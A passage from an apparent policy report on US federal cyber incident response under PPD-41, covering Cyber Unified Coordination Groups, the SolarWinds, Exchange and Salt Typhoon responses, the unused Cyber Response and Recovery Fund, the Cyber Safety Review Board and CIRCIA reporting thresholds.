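Agencies also have to prepare before an incident. The annex gave every regular CRG member 90 days to write "enhanced coordination procedures", which are plans for an incident too big for the agency's normal staff to handle. When an agency activates them, it assigns dedicated leaders, staff, rooms and communications to the incident. Each agency must have a trained senior executive ready to oversee its part in a Cyber UCG, and departments responsible for several sectors need one for each sector. The annex also set deadlines of 150 days for updating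 training and 180 days for including PPD-41 in exercises, but no deadline for forming a group once an incident begins.

If a cyber incident has physical effects, such as a flood after someone tampers with a dam, the Cyber UCG forms a combined group with the agency or coordination group managing the physical damage. The 2016 plan includes a table that matches the cyber severity schema to the activation levels of FEMA's national coordination center. The scales run in opposite directions, so a level 5 cyber emergency corresponds to a level 1 disaster. Cyber levels 3 and 4 both correspond to disaster level 2. The 2024 draft separates cyber response from disaster response more firmly, leaving harm to people and physical infrastructure to the disaster system.

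A Cyber UCG dissolves when agencies no longer need their enhanced procedures for threat and asset response, or when a single agency can handle what remains. The chair of the CRG then orders a review, and the CRG receives a report on it within 30 days. Agencies must revise their plans where the report shows a need. The annex does not require anyone to send the report to Congress or publish it.

### The limits of its authority

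Each agency in a Cyber UCG keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise and the law allows it. PPD-41 cites the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency pay another for goods or services, as an example of a law that would govern such an agreement.

If an attack on one federal agency's computer system disrupts several others, the annex requires the White House budget office and the lead agencies for threat and asset response to give the system's owner a joint written recommendation on when to restart it. The owner still makes the decision, even though the others may suffer if the system restarts too early.

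The group has even less control over companies. It cannot order a company to join, hand over data, disconnect a server or install an update. Its members keep their existing powers, so the FBI can still ask a judge for a search warrant and a regulator can still enforce its rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Secretary of Energy can also order electricity companies to take emergency measures during a declared grid security emergency, which can arise from a cyber intrusion. That power comes from a statute, and forming a Cyber UCG does not activate it.

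### An invented incident, from first notice to stand-down

Suppose an electricity company serving four million people finds an intruder in the computers that control its substations. The company is on the Secretary's list. PPD-41 sets no timetable for the steps that follow, so the timing in this example is invented.

On Monday, the company calls its local FBI office. The FBI must quickly notify the other relevant agencies, so CISA and the Department of Energy hear about it that morning. FBI agents start collecting evidence at the company's offices, and CISA specialists help its engineers work out which substations are at risk. The power is still on, and the three federal cyber centers agree to rate the incident level 2 because they don't yet know whether the intruder can cut it.

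On Tuesday, CISA finds the same intruder in a second electricity company. Intelligence analysts link the intruder's tools to a foreign military, and the centers raise the rating to level 3, which makes the incident significant. Because it also affects a listed company, a Cyber UCG must form. If neither company had been on the list, the Department of Energy and the FBI could have requested a group.

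The FBI, CISA, ODNI and the Department of Energy assign senior executives. Both electricity companies and the manufacturer of the substation controls agree to join.

On Wednesday, the members disagree. The FBI wants to watch the intruder for two more days to look for other victims, but CISA wants to shut the intruder out immediately. Neither can overrule the other, so they take the dispute to the CRG, which can refer it to the Deputies Committee. While officials prepare for that meeting, the first company disconnects its control systems from the internet, as it is entitled to do, and the FBI can no longer watch the intruder.

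**Thursday.** The second company moves more slowly, and the intruder cuts power to 300,000 homes. FEMA and the affected states begin helping people who depend on electric medical equipment. The Cyber UCG combines with the group managing the blackout so the engineers restoring power know which substations are safe to reconnect. The company announces the attack, and federal officials coordinate their statement with the company. CISA sends other electricity companies a technical warning that leaves out the victims' names.

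Three weeks later, power is back and both companies have removed the intruder. The FBI is still investigating but no longer needs the other agencies' help, so the group dissolves. The CRG chair orders a review, which will probably cover what happened on Wednesday.

### Is the lack of powers a weakness?

On Tuesday, the group's lack of powers was an advantage, because no one had to ask Congress for money, establish that a legal emergency existed or explain to a judge why the government was taking over a company's network. The companies could join without submitting to new orders, which probably made it easier for their lawyers to agree.

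On Wednesday it was a weakness, because the dispute had to go to the CRG, where the FBI and DHS also have seats, and might have gone higher. The UCG could not make the first company wait or the second hurry. It also had no budget of its own, so each agency had to supply its own staff and resources.

The missing powers would not have solved everything. An official with authority over both companies might have sided with the FBI and left the intruder inside for two more days, with worse results. The company's engineers also knew more about its substations than anyone in Washington did.

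A body with its own legal powers could also form quickly if Congress had defined its trigger and authority beforehand. Obama could not create such powers with a directive, so he could only set up a group without them. Such a group suits an incident in which the members already have the necessary legal powers and mainly need to coordinate. If no member can lawfully do what the incident requires, the group can't do it either, however quickly it forms.

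## 2016 to 2026: when the group has been convened

Three Cyber UCGs are publicly known. The White House announced two, for the SolarWinds breach in December 2020 and the attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in March 2021. The press revealed the third, which the government formed in October 2024 after Chinese hackers got into US telecommunications networks. There were very probably others. A former official quoted in Slate's *The Wrong Hack* (2020) said the Obama administration invoked PPD-41 "fairly routinely" in its final months, but the usual public counts include none of those occasions.

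### WannaCry and NotPetya

Slate also reported that the Trump administration had never invoked the directive before SolarWinds. But CyberScoop's *White House activates cyber emergency response under Obama-era directive* cited a source familiar with the process who said the administration had used the group several times since January 2017 but rarely acknowledged it. Neither article named an earlier incident. CyberScoop's account is somewhat easier to believe, because its source only had to know of a few cases, while ruling out any earlier use would require knowing about every meeting of a body that often works in secret.

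If there was a lull, Trump's decision to abolish the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator in spring 2018 may help explain it. Under PPD-41's annex, the coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chairs the CRG.

That cannot explain 2017, when two attacks looked like obvious candidates. In May, a program called WannaCry locked computer files, affecting more than 200,000 users in 151 countries, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record (2017). It briefly crippled Britain's National Health Service. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put its operations center on alert, for the first time mainly because of a cyberattack, Federal News Network reported. Early feedback on the department's central role was positive, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Examining the Role of HHS in Health Care Cybersecurity* (2017). But an HHS notice (2017)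 shows that two large multistate hospital systems were still struggling with WannaCry on June 2, about three weeks after the attack.

NotPetya followed in late June. It looked like ransomware too, but Chief Healthcare Executive says both programs were weapons of hostile foreign governments and caused massive disruption and financial losses. NotPetya cost American companies, including the drugmaker Merck and the delivery company FedEx, hundreds of millions of dollars.

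Both attacks should have counted as significant. NotPetya did demonstrable harm to the economy. WannaCry is a closer case because it did fairly little harm to American hospitals, but the PPD-41 threshold depends on likely harm. On the first day, officials could see that British hospitals were in trouble and had little reason to assume American ones would be spared.

Even a significant incident requires the government to form a group only if it affects an operator on the Secretary of Homeland Security's confidential list or if two agencies ask for one. WannaCry's clearest effects in the United States were in a single sector, and the department responsible for that sector was already coordinating the response. The argument for a group is stronger for NotPetya, which damaged companies in several industries at once.

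### SolarWinds, December 2020

Much of the federal government used Orion, network management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In February 2020 the intruders began adding malicious code to a file that SolarWinds sent to customers in its regular updates from late March to early June.

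The code stayed dormant for about two weeks after a customer installed it, then sent information about the customer's systems to the Russians, who chose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update but that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100. A White House official told GAO that nine federal agencies were among the victims.

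A private company found the breach. FireEye, a security firm that the Russians had also hacked, discovered evidence of the campaign in November 2020 and made it public in December. The government then moved quickly:

- On Sunday, December 13, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected Orion products.
- On Monday, the CRG met to discuss the technical evidence and which organizations the attackers might have reached.
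- On Tuesday, the National Security Council announced a Cyber UCG, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *National Security Council sets up coordinated government response to SolarWinds hack* (2020).
- On Wednesday, the three lead agencies described their roles in FBI, CISA and ODNI's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*.

The group formed two days after CISA's order, at least two weeks after FireEye's discovery and almost nine months after the first tainted updates. The two-day gap is the fairest measure of how well PPD-41 worked, because agencies cannot coordinate a response to something nobody has noticed. But the most forceful step, CISA's order to disconnect, came before the group existed and relied on a power CISA already had.

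The group met daily at first, then a few times a week. The National Security Council met weekly with its members and received daily reports from ODNI. The FBI sent a team to collect evidence, and CISA released a tool called Sparrow that helped organizations look for suspicious activity in Microsoft cloud accounts. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is not one of PPD-41's three leads, supplied intelligence and technical advice. On January 5 the agencies announced that the attackers were probably Russian (Intelligence Community News, *US stands up Cyber Unified Coordination Group*). The FBI and the Justice Department narrowed the estimate of victims from a worst case of 16,800 to fewer than 100 targeted organizations outside government, which let them concentrate on the ones that needed help.

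The response continued after Biden took office on January 20, with Anne Neuberger, his deputy national security adviser for cyber, in charge. The White House did not formally announce her role until mid-February, although a spokeswoman had already said that Neuberger had been leading the work from the first day, according to FCW's *White House stands down groups tackling SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* (2021). Meanwhile, ITPro's *Senators criticize the ‘disjointed and disorganized’ SolarWinds hack response* reports that senators called the response "disjointed and disorganized" and pointed to the framework in PPD-41. The government had already formed a Cyber UCG, as PPD-41 provides, but such a group has three lead agencies and no single head, so forming one does not establish whom Congress should hold responsible.

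### Microsoft Exchange, March 2021

In early March 2021, while the SolarWinds group was still at work, Microsoft disclosed that attackers were using previously unknown flaws to get into the Exchange email servers that many organizations ran on their own premises. About 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk. The attackers, whom the White House later linked to China's Ministry of State Security, had begun as early as January. They could leave behind web shells, small programs that let them return even after a customer had fixed the flaws. On March 3, CISA ordered federal agencies to patch their servers or disconnect them.

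The National Security Council formed a second Cyber UCG the following week, according to *Statements by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber* (Psaki and Neuberger, 2021). That was five to eleven days after CISA's order. The group's leaders met on March 15 according to the White House, or March 16 according to GAO.

About ten companies took part. Psaki and Neuberger said that companies were attending a leadership meeting for the first time. GAO found that companies had also participated in the SolarWinds group, but that only the Exchange group made them formal partners. The companies helped the government track how many servers remained unpatched and pointed out obstacles that officials needed to remove. The White House also asked Microsoft for a solution simple enough for small businesses, and Microsoft released a one-click tool that applied a temporary fix.

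In April, the Justice Department obtained a warrant to remove web shells from victims' servers in the United States. This was far more intrusive than anything a coordination group could order, and the department would have needed the same warrant even if the group had never formed.

On April 13, Microsoft released fixes for another set of Exchange flaws. Neuberger (2021), in *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber & Emerging Technologies*, told agencies to install the fixes immediately and said the government would build on the coordination group's approach if the flaws became a "major incident". PPD-41 allows officials to treat an exploitable flaw itself as a cyber incident, but the White House chose to wait for signs of greater harm.

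Six days later, it stood down both groups. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) cited "vastly increased patching" and a drop in victims. The SolarWinds group had lasted about four months and the Exchange group five to six weeks. Some work on SolarWinds was unfinished. CISA issued more instructions on April 22, and in May it published a guide to evicting the intruders, with a deadline of July 16 or 90 days after an agency discovered them. Standing down the group before this work was finished fits PPD-41's annex, which allows a group to dissolve once a single agency can manage what remains.

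### What GAO found

GAO published its review of both responses in January 2022. Officials from three of the four agencies involved, counting the NSA, told the auditors that the groups had improved coordination by giving everyone one place to talk. Three also said that working with companies had made the response more efficient. These agencies had run the responses themselves, so their praise is weak evidence. Nobody measured how they would have done without a group, but the one-click tool and the shorter list of SolarWinds victims are at least concrete results.

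Officials told GAO that sharing information was slow because police, intelligence agencies and companies worked under different rules about secrecy. Officials from ODNI and CISA wanted a shared channel other than email. An ODNI official also said that staff had distributed information by hand when the process should have been automatic.

Evidence was also often missing. Investigators rely on logs, the records that computers keep of who did what. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none. The Russians had been inside some networks for months, so the records of their arrival could have disappeared before anyone looked. Of the 12 agencies that gave GAO reports on lessons learned, eight said gaps in logs or network coverage had delayed their response.

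GAO's figures also show that agencies can apply the same test very differently. The White House budget office defines a "major incident" on federal systems partly in the words PPD-41 uses for a significant one. The White House formed Cyber UCGs for both the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange breaches, yet only five of the 24 largest agencies reported SolarWinds to Congress as a major incident, and none reported Exchange. Much of this difference is reasonable, since each agency judged the effect on its own systems and some had suffered no intrusion. But 16 of the 19 agencies that did not report SolarWinds gave GAO no explanation.

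The reviews that the annex requires after a group dissolves were also patchy. The National Security Council conducted a 60-day review of SolarWinds but restricted it to official use, so GAO could describe it only in outline. Several officials told GAO that there would be no formal review of Exchange. Skipping that review was a poor choice, because the Exchange group was the one with companies as formal partners, and the White House had just called that partnership a precedent for future incidents.

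### The Ukraine group

The Congressional Research Service counts one more Cyber UCG, which it dates to 2023 and links to Russia's war on Ukraine. This is probably the group DHS announced in February 2022, when Biden put the department in charge of preparing for the war's possible effects in the United States. DHS acknowledged that there were no specific threats to the country at the time, according to Nextgov's *Biden Puts DHS in Charge of Russia-Ukraine Threats to the Homeland* (2022).

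The Ukraine group was probably not a Cyber UCG. FBI and CISA's *Joint Message from the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2022) calls it a Unified Coordination Group, the name for the disaster-relief bodies on which PPD-41's groups are modeled. DHS had set up a similar group the year before for the evacuation from Afghanistan. The Ukraine group had one lead department and no incident to respond to, whereas a Cyber UCG normally has three lead agencies and is formed for a particular significant incident. Cyberattacks were among the group's main concerns, but on this evidence it was a general preparedness group.

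### Salt Typhoon, October 2024

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government. In 2024 it emerged that they had broken into several American telecommunications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. They may have reached the systems carriers use for court-approved wiretaps, from which China could have learned whom the US government was watching. In testimony to a House committee, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) said that nine telecommunications and internet companies were affected.

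The FBI began investigating in late spring 2024, a senior official told reporters in remarks published by MeriTalk. Microsoft discovered some of the intrusions in September, and newspapers reported them in early October. The White House reportedly formed a Cyber UCG on October 8, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Nakashima, citing anonymous sources, reported in *White House forms emergency team to deal with China espionage hack* that the decision came at a meeting of deputy secretaries. The FBI, CISA and the National Security Council declined to comment.

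So the group formed roughly four months after the investigation began. This was slower than for SolarWinds, but the FBI may at first have seen only isolated malicious activity, and it is not publicly known when officials realized how far it had spread. Even in October, investigators did not know how the hackers had got in, which made them difficult to remove.

It is also unclear whether any telecommunications company joined the group. White House officials met with the companies' executives to share intelligence on November 22, more than six weeks after the group formed, according to NTD's *White House Officials Meet With Telecom Executives Over China Hack* (2024). In the Exchange response, companies joined a leadership meeting within days after that group formed. The government does not appear to have announced when the Salt Typhoon group stood down.

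### Speed, consistency and secrecy

Several other incidents of the period look serious enough to justify a group. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the East Coast. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a dangerous flaw in Log4j, free software built into many other programs. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) could not establish whether the government formed a Cyber UCG for any of them.

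| Incident | Cyber UCG? | Days to convening | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | None confirmed | Not known | HHS coordinated the health sector's response to WannaCry |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Yes | 2 from CISA's order; at least 15 from FireEye's discovery | Stood down April 19, 2021; restricted review |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Yes | 5 to 11 from CISA's order | Stood down April 19, 2021; no formal review planned |
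| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Unclear | Not known | No group announced |
| Log4j, 2021 | Unclear | Not known | No group announced |
| War in Ukraine, 2022 | Doubtful | No incident had occurred | DHS led preparations |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Unclear | Not known | No group announced |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Yes, according to press reports | Roughly 120 from the start of the FBI's investigation | No public end date |

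No Cyber UCG for a conventional cyber incident after Salt Typhoon appears to be publicly known.

In all three confirmed cases, the group formed within two weeks of the incident becoming public. Harry and Gallagher had feared that officials would lose time improvising a severity rating, but the cases show little sign of this once an incident was public. Salt Typhoon suggests that officials may take much longer to form a group while an incident is secret. Three cases are too few to show that publicity matters more than harm in prompting the White House to act. The sample is also skewed, because if officials formed a group over an intrusion that never became public, they probably kept the group secret too.

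The Congressional Research Service called the criteria for forming a group "equivocal and inconsistently applied". The criteria are clearly equivocal. It is also plausible that they have been applied inconsistently, since it is hard to see why the Exchange attacks would need a group and the shutdown of a major fuel pipeline would not. But officials may have formed a group for Colonial Pipeline, or decided that existing arrangements were enough, and PPD-41 permits either.

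The Congressional Research Service points out that agencies must report major incidents to Congress, but there is no such requirement for significant incidents, and nobody has to report that a group has formed. Some groups have good reason to be secret, since a spy inside a telephone network may hide better or destroy evidence if officials announce that they are looking for him. This justifies a delay, and perhaps a confidential notice to Congress instead of a public one, but it does not justify having no duty to tell Congress even years later.

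### The response plan and its unfinished update

The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a new version of the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, and CISA had until the end of 2024 to finish it. CISA published a draft that December.

The draft would move severity ratings from three operational centers to the CRG. Because the CRG can already order a Cyber UCG, one body could both decide that an incident is significant and form the UCG. This might make decisions more consistent, because the same officials would compare each incident with earlier ones. It might also slow them, since the CRG has many more members than the three centers and needs a consensus.

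CISA also describes a detection phase, in which agencies and companies pool what they know about an incident's scale before anyone decides how severe it is. The plan's activities begin at level 2 of the severity schema, one level below significant. At this stage, CISA could bring together companies and other organizations through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, without waiting for a Cyber UCG. Agencies and companies could have worked this way in the months between the FBI's first inquiries into Salt Typhoon and the deputies' meeting in October. But the draft sets no limit on how long detection can last.

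The draft keeps the threshold for a significant incident at level 3, where an incident "may trigger" a Cyber UCG. It also keeps the required review of each group but does not explain what should happen if the White House skips the review, as it apparently did after the Exchange incident.

CISA said the draft gave organizations outside the federal government "a defined path" to take part in the response, but for most of them that path leads to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative rather than the Cyber UCG. The White House had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the 2021 Exchange incident, when it credited the one-click tool to companies' involvement at both the executive and the tactical level.

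Public comments on the draft update closed on February 14, 2025. In August 2025, CISA's web page for the plan, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still showed the update only as a draft, so the existing plan, which predates CISA, remained in force.

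## 2021 and 2022: a formal declaration, a fund and a review board

In May 2021, President Biden ordered DHS to set up a board to investigate significant cyber incidents, as defined in PPD-41. In November, Congress copied most of that definition into a law that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security formally declare such an incident and spend money on the response.

### The significant incident declaration

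Congress passed the Cyber Response and Recovery Act in 2021 as part of that year's infrastructure act. It created the only formal declaration in the federal cyber response system, since PPD-41 has none. The act mentions neither PPD-41 nor the coordination group formed under it, so the Secretary of Homeland Security can make a declaration when no group exists, and a group can do all its work without a declaration.

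The law's text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires the Secretary to make two findings:

- A specific significant incident has occurred or is likely to occur imminently.
- Other available resources are likely to be insufficient to respond to it or mitigate it effectively.

The second finding has no equivalent in PPD-41. An incident can do grave harm and still not justify a declaration if CISA and the other agencies can manage with the money and people they already have.

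The Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, but doesn't need the director's agreement. The Secretary cannot delegate the decision. The law never requires a declaration, because it provides only that the Secretary "may" make one, and it sets no deadline for deciding.

A declaration lasts 120 days unless the Secretary ends it sooner, and the Secretary can renew it as often as necessary. Each declaration or renewal must appear in the Federal Register within 72 hours, without naming any affected person or company. The Secretary must also notify Congress immediately, explaining why existing resources are not enough and identifying the attacker if known. A fuller report, due within 180 days, must account for the money and assess whether the declaration helped. Only an annex to the report can be classified.

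Congress added much of what PPD-41 lacks, including a named decision-maker, written reasons and an end date, but it kept the open-ended test of harm instead of setting numerical thresholds.

### What a declaration releases

After a declaration, CISA's director must coordinate the asset response of every federal agency involved and work with the law enforcement agencies that are investigating. CISA can also draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. *Senate Report 117-257*, on a separate bill with the same provisions, describes the Fund as a way to give direct support to public and private organizations after significant attacks.

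The Fund can pay for specialists to hunt for intruders, analyze malicious software and protect networks. CISA can provide this help free or ask for reimbursement. CISA can also make grants, including to private companies, for new hardware, software or contract staff. Recipients must report exactly how they used the money, which must add to other government funding rather than replace it.

A declaration gives the government no new power over companies. According to the U.S. Code, Congress intended it to enable "voluntary assistance to non-Federal entities".

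In the invented attack on two electricity companies, the Secretary could have made a declaration on Thursday, when 300,000 homes lost power, if CISA had too few specialists to search every other company at risk. The Fund could then have paid contractors to search them and helped the second company replace its damaged controls. But the declaration would not have settled Wednesday's argument between the FBI and CISA, and the Secretary still could not have ordered either company to disconnect.

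### How the definition differs from PPD-41's

| Element | PPD-41 | 2021 law |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A "cyber incident", on or through a computer network | An "incident", as the 2014 law on federal information security defines it |
| Groups | "group of related cyber incidents that together are" likely to do the harm | "a group of related incidents" |
| Likelihood | "likely to result in demonstrable harm" | "results, or is likely to result, in demonstrable harm" |
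| National interests | National security interests, foreign relations, economy | The same |
| Public interests | Public confidence, civil liberties, public health and safety | The same |
| Whose | "the American people" | "the people of the United States" |
| Exclusions | None | National security systems and certain military and intelligence systems |

The list of harms is identical, and the change from "the American people" probably makes no practical difference. Adding "results" makes clear that the Secretary can act on harm that has already happened.

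The difference in how the two define "incident" matters more. The 2021 law has no counterpart to PPD-41's vulnerability clause, so if researchers found a dangerous flaw that nobody had exploited, the Secretary would have to find that a specific incident was imminent before making a declaration. A faulty software update also fits the 2021 law less well than PPD-41, because the 2014 definition it uses requires either a lack of lawful authority or a violation of law or security policy.

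Under the exclusions, the Secretary could count only the harm from the hospital attacks if the same intruder hit a hospital chain and a classified Pentagon network.

### A fund that nobody has used

Congress authorized $20 million a year for the Fund through September 2028. It appropriated five annual deposits, for 2022 to 2026, and the *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* (2024) puts the total at $100 million. A quarter of one percent of each deposit goes to DHS's inspector general, which leaves $19.95 million a year for CISA.

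DHS had spent none of the fund's money by September 30, 2025. The White House's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), part of the proposed budget for fiscal 2027, shows an unspent balance of $80 million on that date, the full amount of the fund's first four deposits. OMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025), a spending record from the same day, shows the 2023 deposit entirely unspent.

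The budget also estimates that CISA would commit $20 million from the Fund in fiscal 2026, all of it for advisory and assistance services. This doesn't imply a declaration, because the law also lets the Secretary use the Fund in advance of one, for example to keep security companies on standby contracts. No declaration appears to be publicly known as of December 2026, and one would be hard to hide because it must be published within 72 hours.

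The Fund was also slow to become usable. According to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund*, which reproduces the White House budget office's spending decisions, DHS could not use the first deposit until five business days after it submitted a final plan for how the Fund would work. The budget office reasonably wanted to know how DHS intended to spend the money, but Congress had meant the Fund for emergencies. OpenOMB also shows that the budget office released none of the 2026 deposit for the first quarter of the fiscal year.

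Salt Typhoon is the best test of the declaration so far, because it is the only confirmed case of a Cyber UCG since the law passed. Forming the group implied that the intrusions were significant, so they very probably met the first condition for a declaration too. There was no declaration, perhaps because a Secretary would have had trouble meeting the second condition, that resources were insufficient. CISA's main operating account is about $2.4 billion for fiscal 2026, and large telecommunications companies can hire their own investigators. Another possible reason is that publishing a notice in the Federal Register, even without company names, could have revealed to the hackers how much the government knew.

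The resources condition may become easier to meet, because a smaller CISA would run short sooner in a large attack. The White House proposed cutting the agency's operating account to about $2.0 billion in fiscal 2027 and its staff from about 3,300 to 2,500. But the same budget has no new deposit for the Fund. While $100 million would pay for a lot of investigators, it is not much for a national emergency. NotPetya alone cost American companies several times that amount.

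The fund's money expires on September 30, 2028. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary's power to declare a significant incident expires on November 15, 2028, seven years after the law passed. Unless Congress extends both, the Secretary will still be able to declare an incident in the six weeks between those dates but will have no money to release.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, required DHS to establish a Cyber Safety Review Board to examine significant cyber incidents as PPD-41 defines them. The order requires the Secretary to convene the Board after a significant cyber incident leads to a Cyber UCG. The president can also order a review, and the Secretary can start one at any time.

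The Board was to review the attackers' activity, the weaknesses they used, and how agencies and others responded. Its members came from the Departments of Defense and Justice, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and private companies. Its chair and deputy chair had to be one federal official and one person from the private sector, in either order.

According to the encyclopedia article *Cyber Safety Review Board*, DHS set up the Board in February 2022 and modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The transportation board can subpoena documents and witnesses. Biden's order did not give the cyber board that power, and he could not have done so without Congress, so companies could refuse to answer the Board's questions. In the order, Biden indirectly acknowledged this problem by asking the Board to recommend a way of "securing the cooperation" of the people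 and companies affected.

The order also told the Board to begin with the SolarWinds breach, but the Board started with the Log4j flaw, as The Verge's *DHS creates Cyber Safety Review Board* reported. Its second review covered break-ins by Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who extorted companies. The third, which CISA announced on the Board's web page, examined a 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, not the 2021 attacks on Exchange servers that customers ran themselves. The Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable, so it could reach an unwelcome finding about a powerful company without a subpoena. However, Microsoft had cooperated, and a company with more to hide might not.

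No Cyber UCG is confirmed for any of those three cases, so the Board apparently reviewed them because the Secretary was free to choose them. The Board never published a review of the incident that Biden specifically wanted it to examine, which did have a Cyber UCG. GAO still rated six of the order's seven requirements for the Board as fully complete by March 2024, and the seventh as partly complete.

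Salt Typhoon was the first case with both a confirmed Cyber UCG and a Board review. The Board did not finish its review. On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The acting Secretary's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

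The memo gave no reason specific to the Board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that some observers considered the Board one of CISA's few bright spots. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a computer scientist who had worked with two other DHS committees called the dismissals dangerous and political, and predicted that the replacements would tell the department what it wanted to hear. A new administration may reasonably want its own advisers, but dismissing investigators in the middle of a case with no one to take over is much harder to defend.

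That May, four Democratic senators asked DHS to re-establish the Board, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). They argued that the dismissals had "undermined cyber defense preparations" in government and business, Cybersecurity Dive reported. As of December 2026, DHS does not appear to have appointed new members. Others want a replacement that would also cover AI. They include the sponsors of a bipartisan bill, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

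### One threshold with several consequences

The White House budget office's test for a "major incident" on federal systems also borrows PPD-41's list of harms. It adds a numerical threshold by counting as major any breach of personal data on at least 100,000 people. CIRCIA, the 2022 reporting law, repeats PPD-41's definition but has the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether an incident meets it.

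| Consequence | Who applies the test | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber UCG | White House committees or the agencies that request a group | None, if they choose to form one |
| Money from the Fund | Secretary of Homeland Security | Other resources are likely insufficient |
| Mandatory Board review | Whoever forms the Cyber UCG | A group has formed |
| Notice of a major incident to Congress | The affected federal agency | The incident involves federal systems or data |

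Reusing the wording spared Congress and the White House from inventing a new test each time, and officials who knew one definition could recognize the others. The wording also let the government reserve money and inquiries for incidents of national importance while still allowing for unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Different people can apply the same definition and reach different decisions, as the agencies' uneven reporting of SolarWinds had already shown. Salt Typhoon led to a Unified Coordination Group and a Cyber Safety Review Board review, but no formal declaration. That difference is defensible because the Secretary of Homeland Security must also decide whether existing funds are insufficient before making a declaration.

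Now that money depends on the threshold, a Secretary could call a modest incident significant to help a favored company or state. The second finding, the public notice and the report to Congress all make this harder. So far, no Secretary has used the money.

Tying inquiries to the Cyber UCG was the weaker choice. The Board reviews how agencies responded, so officials who form a group know they are also starting an investigation of themselves, which gives them a reason to coordinate informally instead. There is no evidence that anyone has avoided forming a group for this reason, but such evidence would be hard to find because the decision leaves little public trace. The link also means that if officials form groups inconsistently, the selection of incidents for mandatory review will be inconsistent too.

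Biden's order did not treat the threshold as final. It asked the Board to propose its own criteria for choosing incidents, and it gave the president and the Secretary other ways to start a review. But the Secretary could still choose the Board's private members, decide every two years whether to extend it, and dismiss everyone on it, as later happened. A board created by Congress, with fixed terms and subpoena power, would have been much harder to stop partway through a case.

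## 2022 to 2026: which incidents CIRCIA would make companies report

PPD-41 gives officials a plan for significant cyber incidents but no way to find out about them. Reporting was voluntary for companies, and the federal government learned of the SolarWinds breach because FireEye disclosed it.

The threshold for reporting an incident needs to be lower than the threshold for government action. A company under attack can see that its own servers are locked, but not whether dozens of other companies have the same problem. If companies had to report only significant incidents, each would have to predict national harm from what it saw on its own network, and most would reasonably decide that their incident did not qualify. Officials could then rarely use PPD-41's clause on groups of related incidents, because they would not hear about the individual attacks.

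President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on March 15, 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns about voluntary reporting after SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. A Senate committee had complained that "no one U.S. Government agency has visibility into all cyber-attacks" on critical infrastructure. CIRCIA makes reporting compulsory but leaves most of the details to a rule that CISA must write, and the duty to report begins only when that rule takes effect.

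### "Substantial" and "significant"

The law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), uses two similar adjectives for two separate tests.

| | Substantial | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Harm to the organization's own systems or operations | Likely harm to the national interests that PPD-41 lists |
| Who decides | The organization, using CISA's definition | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
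| What follows | The organization must report to CISA | CISA must review the incident and publicize ways to prevent similar ones |

The review is mandatory only if an incident passes both tests and the victim is a covered entity (an organization that must report under the rule). It is also much smaller than a Cyber UCG, and neither requires the other.

CIRCIA defines a significant cyber incident slightly more narrowly than PPD-41 does, because Congress left out events that "imminently, but not actually" put computers or data in jeopardy. The definition still covers cases where hackers are already inside a network, but not a flaw that nobody has exploited.

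The most useful link between reporting and PPD-41 is CISA's duty to make the information in each report available, within 24 hours of receiving it, to the federal department responsible for the sector and to other agencies the president selects. Under PPD-41, a Cyber UCG must be formed if two agencies in the Cyber Response Group request one. With CIRCIA in force, those agencies would have the company's information within a day of its report.

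Once the rule is in effect, CISA must also brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports and the trends in them. These briefings would partly make up for the lack of any duty to tell Congress about significant incidents, but the law does not require CISA to identify which incidents the Secretary has found significant.

### The four tests for a substantial incident

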